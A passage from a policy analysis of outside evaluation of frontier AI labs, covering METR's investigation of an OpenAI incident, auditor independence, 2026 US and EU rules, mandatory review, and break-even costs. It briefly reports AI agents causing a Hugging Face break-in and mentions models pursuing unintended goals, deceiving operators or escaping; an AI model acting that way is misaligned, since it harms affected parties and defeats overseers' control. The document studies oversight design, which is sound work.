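The agreed scope excluded other important questions, so METR did not assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, how training produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that the company also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see that report before publication or check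 its claims. Its investigation is good evidence about what the agents did, but not about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms. METR's private report included more than 100 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR stood by its findings but admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

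The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A rule requiring evaluation only before release would not have covered it.

### How access goes wrong

An evaluator paid by the developer has a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues favour disclosing financial ties, and standardising contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. METR's admission suggests that refusing a fee isn't enough, because an evaluator also needs to be invited back. An assessor should check whether the evaluation states who paid for it, and whether the evaluator has ever published something that a client disliked.

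Signs of a short deadline are that the evaluator uses only existing tests, runs each of them once, and describes the results as preliminary. It is also a bad sign if the report doesn't say how many days the evaluator had.

It can be hard to notice that the evaluator tested a different version of the model from the one customers or staff later use, because the name may stay the same after the developer retrains the model, changes its filters or gives it new tools. The evaluator can record a digital fingerprint of the model's file during the test and compare it with the file used later. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal a change in the filters or tools, so the evaluator should record those settings separately.

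When a developer vetoes publication, the usual sign is that it announced an evaluation and no report followed. Vetoes can also make the published results misleading. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time and the developer hires five evaluators, who each run 300 independent trials. Each evaluator has about a 5% chance of seeing no failures, but there is about a 22% chance that at least one of the five will see none. If one does and the developer vetoes the other four reports, the public sees only the report with no failures. Listing every evaluation publicly before it starts would reveal which reports are missing.

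### What a dominant owner makes harder

A developer controlled by one owner can still agree to outside tests, as xAI has with CAISI. But NIST describes the resulting improvements as voluntary, so Musk could accept the tests and ignore the findings. Evaluators can take a bad result to independent directors, who might overrule the chief executive, but at the example lab the founder can replace the directors. Evaluators there also need a way to report results to an authority outside the company.

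The founder could also end the evaluation as soon as the evaluator found a problem. The contract should therefore require the lab to pay the whole fee in advance to an independent third party, which would release it to the evaluator whatever the result. It should also let the evaluator announce that the evaluation ended early, and send the findings to the founder, the directors and the authority at the same time.

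Staff who help the evaluator are at risk too. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had been its technical contact for METR, although OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns. If the founder controls every job, the lab should give staff a written list of what they may tell the evaluator, so that the founder can't decide afterwards that someone said too much.

The evaluator, not the founder, should choose whom to interview. Suppose 4 of the 20 people who know about the strongest model also know that the founder told staff to ignore a failed test. If the founder picks five people to interview, the founder can leave out all four. If the evaluator picks five at random, there is a 72% chance of including at least one of the four, and picking ten raises it to 96%. Interviewing all 20 in private would be better, because the founder couldn't work out from the list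 of interviews who had mentioned the test.

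## How to decide whether outside access should be required by law

A contract can settle what an evaluator sees at the example lab, but only if the founder agrees to it. A law could require access without the founder's consent. Lawmakers considering such a law have to ask how much it would add to existing voluntary schemes, and who would gain the power to stop a model. In this section, "release" means making a model available to anyone outside the company, so internal use doesn't count.

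### The rules in December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to four layers of control over frontier models. Staff monitor each model during training and use, and an internal team checks the monitoring. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

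The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
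- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. It will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance, in the wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors' work has no deadline. A company could therefore keep all these promises before any outsider tests a model.

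A separate scheme, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, invites developers to let the government test a model up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but the White House shortened the period after industry objections, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly reviewed and edited a non-public draft of the testing framework that followed (Fortune, 2026, citing Politico).

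California's SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluation. A large developer has to describe in its published safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when it releases a new frontier model, disclose how far they were involved. A developer that used none could probably comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The state legislature first passed a version that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law appears to have dropped the ban.

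Europe goes further by requiring developers that sign the EU's code of practice to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a developer that follows the code complies with the AI Act, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki lists two exemptions, one for a model "similarly safe" to another that already complies and one for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. The second could excuse many developers while evaluators are scarce.

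Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, access to a model or its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can remove a dangerous model from the market, but developers don't need its approval to release a model.

Congress has passed no comparable law. On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Any senator can block such a request by objecting, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, and Senator Ted Cruz objected. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, and given it access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz thought this gave the board and the department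 too much authority, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He wanted a role for "independent judges" instead.

Cruz was also negotiating a bipartisan bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. It would have let the government block an unsafe model's release, let the developer challenge that decision in federal court, and overridden state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). By late September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have a bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, that would rely on licensed private auditors (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

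| Rule or proposal | Status | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Only the company |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Only the company |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | SB 53 in force; RAISE Act from 1 January 2027 | Only the company, though the state can seek fines |
| EU AI Act | In force | Only the company beforehand; the Commission can demand a recall afterwards |
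| Warner's September bill | Blocked | Unclear, though the board could enforce its standards |
| Bipartisan Senate draft | Stalled | The US government, unless a court disagreed |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |

Even without these rules, the US government effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 by issuing an export control directive. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the government already has a standing veto over releases and that a law should make its use more predictable.

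### The case for a mandate

A voluntary scheme covers only the developers that agree to join, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse. Suppose 10% of developers are hiding a serious danger. If 90% of the safe developers and 30% of the dangerous ones accept a review, it covers 84% of all developers but misses most of the dangerous ones. Safe Superintelligence, one of the most secretive companies, is not among the accord's six signatories. As Sexton points out, developers that join can also leave at any time. At a developer dominated by its owner, one person can make that decision.

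Outsiders who depend on an invitation may also hold back in what they publish. The evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in admitted that they worried about discouraging future invitations, and that this affected what they published. A legal right of access would remove much of that worry.

Sexton compares AI to cars, medicines and nuclear technology as products that the United States vets before they reach the public. The comparison works for medicines and nuclear reactors, which a regulator has to approve in advance. Cars are a poor example because American manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the regulator mostly checks afterwards. OceanGate, which refused to have its Titan submersible classed, is a better argument for compulsory inspection. These comparisons show that vetting in advance is normal for some dangerous products, but AI evaluators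 don't have well-established methods like the trials that drug regulators use.

Applying the same rules to every developer also makes caution cheaper. Suppose a developer would lose $1 billion by delaying a model for a review, $800 million of it from customers switching to a rival. If the rival has to wait too, most of those customers have no reason to switch, and the delay costs the developer closer to $200 million. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies approaching the largest stock-market listings in history would restrain themselves.

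A coalition of advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted the government, not the companies, to set the standards that auditors apply.

### The case against

CAISI would probably do much of the testing, but it is small. Sexton gives its budget as $15 million a year, while ABC News later reported $10 million. He wants Congress to provide at least $100 million, which is roughly half the cost of renting chips for the example lab's single training run. The United States can easily afford that, but hiring will be harder because developers pay much more than the government does. A mandate that took effect before CAISI had the staff would lead to long queues or superficial reviews.

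A mandate could also make leaks more likely. An earlier Warner bill, the Secure AI Act of July 2026, would have made developers give the National Security Agency their models' weights and the software needed to run them, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). An agency that held several companies' weights would be a tempting target for spies. But a law can require access without making companies hand over their weights, because reviewers can work on the companies' premises.

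A review before release doesn't stop American companies from developing their models, because a company can keep using the new model internally and start training the next one. The example lab uses its strongest model internally for five months anyway, which is long enough for three 45-day reviews in a row. Some opponents fear that delays would help China in what Cruz describes as an economic and ideological race, and this argument would be strong if reviews did stop development.

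Delay is a more serious problem if reviews overrun. Sexton notes that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, while developers release new models every few months. A legal deadline would help, but it has to leave enough time for testing. Warner's July bill would have given the NSA 21 calendar days, or about 15 business days, which is less than the 20 business days in the EU's code. His September bill allowed about 32 business days.

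The Fable 5 directive shows how officials could misuse a veto. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but got a very different response, and that Anthropic had recently fallen out with the Department of War. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. In August, five Democratic senators, including Warner, asked the administration to explain its unpredictable oversight, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

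Nobody outside the government can rule out that politics decided the Fable 5 case, though none of this proves it. Sexton replies that a proper statute would be harder to abuse than improvised orders, since it could require published criteria and equal treatment. That is plausible, but unless Congress also limited the existing export control powers, a new veto would give a president who wanted to punish a company a second way to do it.

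A review also has fixed costs, which burden a small company more. If a review cost $1 million, it would add about 0.5% to the example lab's chip rental bill, and a law that applied only to training runs of that size would spare most small developers. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold also protects them, but it exempts a secretive company that sells nothing. Warner's July bill instead covered any model that poses serious risks or "could be modified" to do so (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), which would include a dangerous model from a company with no revenue. It might also include a small firm that had adapted somebody else's model, and the firm might need expensive tests to find out whether the bill applied to it.

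### How a required review failed at Boeing

A mandatory review can also give false assurance, because people trust a product that the government has approved. American law requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve a new airliner's design before airlines can use it. But the agency can delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees.

Boeing's 737 MAX had a new system, MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about these changes, partly because two Boeing employees had deceived them, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA approved the aircraft in 2017.

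The first crash happened in October 2018. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots what to do if the system malfunctioned but let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash followed in March 2019.

The review failed partly because some reviewers had an outdated picture of the system and got much of their information from the company. After the first crash, the regulator had evidence of serious danger and could have grounded the aircraft, but chose not to. The same could happen with AI if a developer retrained a model after its test, or if officials hesitated to block a popular product.

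Airliners are very safe overall, and the FAA has delegated work to manufacturers for decades, so one failed review doesn't mean that aviation would be safer without reviews. The case is much better evidence about how to design a review. An AI law should let reviewers choose what to examine and require the developer to notify them of any important change.

A weak review can increase the danger if the developer relies on it. Suppose 1% of models have a serious flaw when they reach the reviewers, who catch 30% of those flaws. The share released with a serious flaw falls to 0.7%. But if the developer's own testers become less careful because someone else will check, and the share reaching the reviewers with a serious flaw rises to 1.5%, then 1.05% of models are released with one, slightly more than the 1% there would have been without any review.

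### Why testing at release can be too late

In January 2025, the evaluator METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that some of the worst dangers arise before release. It warned that thieves could steal a model as soon as its weights exist, employees could secretly misuse it, and the model itself could pursue goals nobody intended while staff were using it or even during training. Crash tests work for cars because a car in the factory is little danger to the public, but a powerful AI model may be dangerous even if no customer ever uses it.

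METR still wants tests before release, which can prevent harm by malicious customers. But it wants developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also recommends forecasting the next model's abilities, securing the weights before training a more powerful model, and monitoring how staff use models.

The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. Warner's September bill would have guaranteed the board access 45 days before release. At the example lab, staff would have used the model for about 107 days by then.

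A law could require outside access at any of three points:

| Trigger | What reviewers could examine | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The company's plans, its security and its forecast of the model's abilities | What the finished model can actually do |
| Before internal use | The model, who may use it, and how the company monitors them | Theft or misbehaviour during training |
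| Before release | The finished product, with its filters and tools | Anything that went wrong during internal use |

Release is the easiest trigger to enforce, because customers notice a new product. A training threshold such as 10^26 operations is also fairly clear, and a developer can predict when its model will reach it. The start of internal use is much harder to define. Researchers try out unfinished versions throughout training, and "widespread" use might mean 20 of the example lab's 400 staff or 200. Lawmakers could instead require a review before a model is given permission to work unsupervised, change the company's code or start training runs.

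A law that applied only at release would give a developer a reason not to release its strongest model. The most secretive developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, could then avoid review for years.

Some current proposals cover earlier stages. ARI's coalition wants evaluations before both internal and external deployment. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, published in October, calls for "continuous" testing by the government and third parties, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) ties the level of scrutiny to the risk at each point in a model's life.

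Reviewers don't need to repeat everything at each stage. The example lab could notify a regulator before it started training, give reviewers full access before the model received risky permissions, and then, before release, have them check only what had changed. This would cost more than a single test, but reviewers would do most of the work while the lab was using the model internally, so that work would not delay the launch.

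### A break-even calculation

A calculation can show when an outside review is worth its cost. Suppose 1% of frontier models still have a grave flaw after the developer's own checks, an outside review catches 30% of those flaws before they do harm, and each review costs $1 billion by delaying the release. Review then prevents a flawed release for 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%, of models. It is worth its cost if each flawed release it prevents would have done more than $1 billion ÷ 0.003, or about $333 billion, in harm.

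US agencies typically value preventing one death at around $13 million, so $333 billion equals roughly 26,000 deaths. An engineered pandemic could easily do that much harm, but a chatbot that gives bad financial advice almost certainly could not. With these figures, a mandate makes sense for catastrophic dangers but not for ordinary product faults.

The answer depends heavily on the developer's own checks. The 1% could arise if 5% of models have a grave flaw when training ends and the developer finds and fixes four-fifths of those flaws. If staff are afraid to object, internal checks might catch only a fifth, leaving 4% of models with a grave flaw.

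| Situation | Flawed models at the start of the review | Flaws the review finds and stops | Cost of delay | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | 30% | $1 billion | $333 billion |
| Weak internal checks | 4% | 30% | $1 billion | $83 billion |
| Weak checks, and an owner who ignores four findings in five | 4% | 6% | $1 billion | $417 billion |
| Good checks, with most of the review during internal use | 1% | 30% | $100 million | $33 billion |

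An outside review is four times as valuable when internal checks are weak, as long as someone acts on the findings. If the owner usually ignores them, the review is worth less than it would be at a well-run company. Outside access may therefore achieve little at an owner-dominated developer unless someone other than the owner can stop the model.

Timing matters even more in this example, because a review that runs mostly during internal use breaks even at a tenth of the original figure. The calculation should also use the cost to society rather than the cost to one company. If $800 million of the $1 billion cost is sales that a rival would gain, society loses only $200 million, and the break-even figure drops to $67 billion.

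The harm in this calculation is the average harm that a flawed model would do, and many flawed models would never cause a disaster. If only one in ten did, the disaster would have to cost about $3.3 trillion for the original review to break even. The sum also leaves out:

- **False alarms.** If reviewers wrongly held back 1% of the sound models, at a cost of $20 billion each, the break-even figure would rise to about $400 billion.
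- **Leaks.** If one review in a thousand leaked secrets that caused as much harm as a grave flaw, the figure would be $500 billion.
- **Deterrence.** A developer that expects a review may fix flaws beforehand. The reviewers would then catch less, although the review would be working.
- **Complacency.** Developers may relax their own tests.
- **Permanent losses.** It is hard to put a price on human extinction or an irreversible seizure of power, and many people would accept a large cost to reduce even a small chance of either.

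Nobody has reliable figures for most of these quantities, including the 1% and the 30%. The calculation shows what a supporter or opponent of a law would have to believe, but it can't prove that Congress should pass one. For example, someone who rejects a catastrophic-risk review because of its cost should be able to say whether they think grave flaws are very rare, reviewers are very bad at finding them, or disasters would be much less harmful than supporters expect.

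### Four ways to design a law

Suppose reviewers at the example lab find that the strongest model gives an untrained person workable help with a biological weapon, and the founder wants to release it anyway. What happens next depends on how the law is designed.

Warner's July bill would give the NSA access but no veto. The NSA would share guidance that the founder could ignore, and King & Spalding note that the developer wouldn't even have to wait for the NSA to finish testing. The lack of a veto limits political misuse, and access would still let officials know about the danger and prepare for it. But the penalty for refusing access would start at only $100,000 a day. If a delay would cost the lab $1 billion, the minimum fine would take 27 years to add up to that much.

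Under a **veto with a deadline**, the government could block the release, but would have to decide by a fixed date and defend its reasons in court if the founder challenged them. The bipartisan Senate draft included the veto and the court challenge. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the founder may release the model if the agency misses the deadline. An understaffed agency could miss it often, which would let dangerous models through if the founder may go ahead and delay safe ones if the founder must wait. As a compromise, the law could allow one short extension, but only if the agency has already found evidence of a specific catastrophic danger.

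**Licensed private auditors.** Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model even during development. Private firms can grow faster than an agency, and Sexton thinks they might be harder for the White House to influence. But he warns that auditors paid by the companies they check could approve models without proper scrutiny. The regulator could reduce this risk by choosing each developer's auditor and paying the auditor from an industry-wide fee. Sexton also warns that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

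According to King & Spalding, developers have proposed a weaker alternative, a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. An industry body would have expertise, but the largest developers might control it.

Government and private reviewers could also share the work. An aide to Cantwell's committee told Roll Call that tests for biological or nuclear weapons may need national security experts, while third parties might be well suited to testing whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape. At the example lab, government testers would handle the weapon finding, and a private auditor could examine how the founder responded to it.

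**Duties triggered by ownership.** A law could require every frontier developer to give outsiders basic access and add duties for developers controlled by one person. At the example lab, the regulator could choose the auditor, receive the findings at the same time as the founder, and have the power to block a release. Stock-exchange rules currently do the opposite by exempting companies with a controlling owner from some requirements for independent directors.

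The extra duties would apply where internal objections are easiest to suppress, but the law would need to define those cases carefully. If it covered only someone with more than half the votes, the example lab's founder could drop to 49% and still win nearly every vote. A better test would be whether one person can block their own dismissal or replace directors who might object. Even that test could miss two founders who always act together.

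Placing additional duties on owner-dominated AI developers also raises a fairness problem, because no study has shown that they have more grave flaws than others. OpenAI has no dominant owner, yet its executives reportedly put speed ahead of a warning about monitoring. Applying the basic duties to every developer would cover companies like OpenAI. The additional duties would rest on the narrower claim that nobody inside the example lab can make the founder act when reviewers find a grave flaw.
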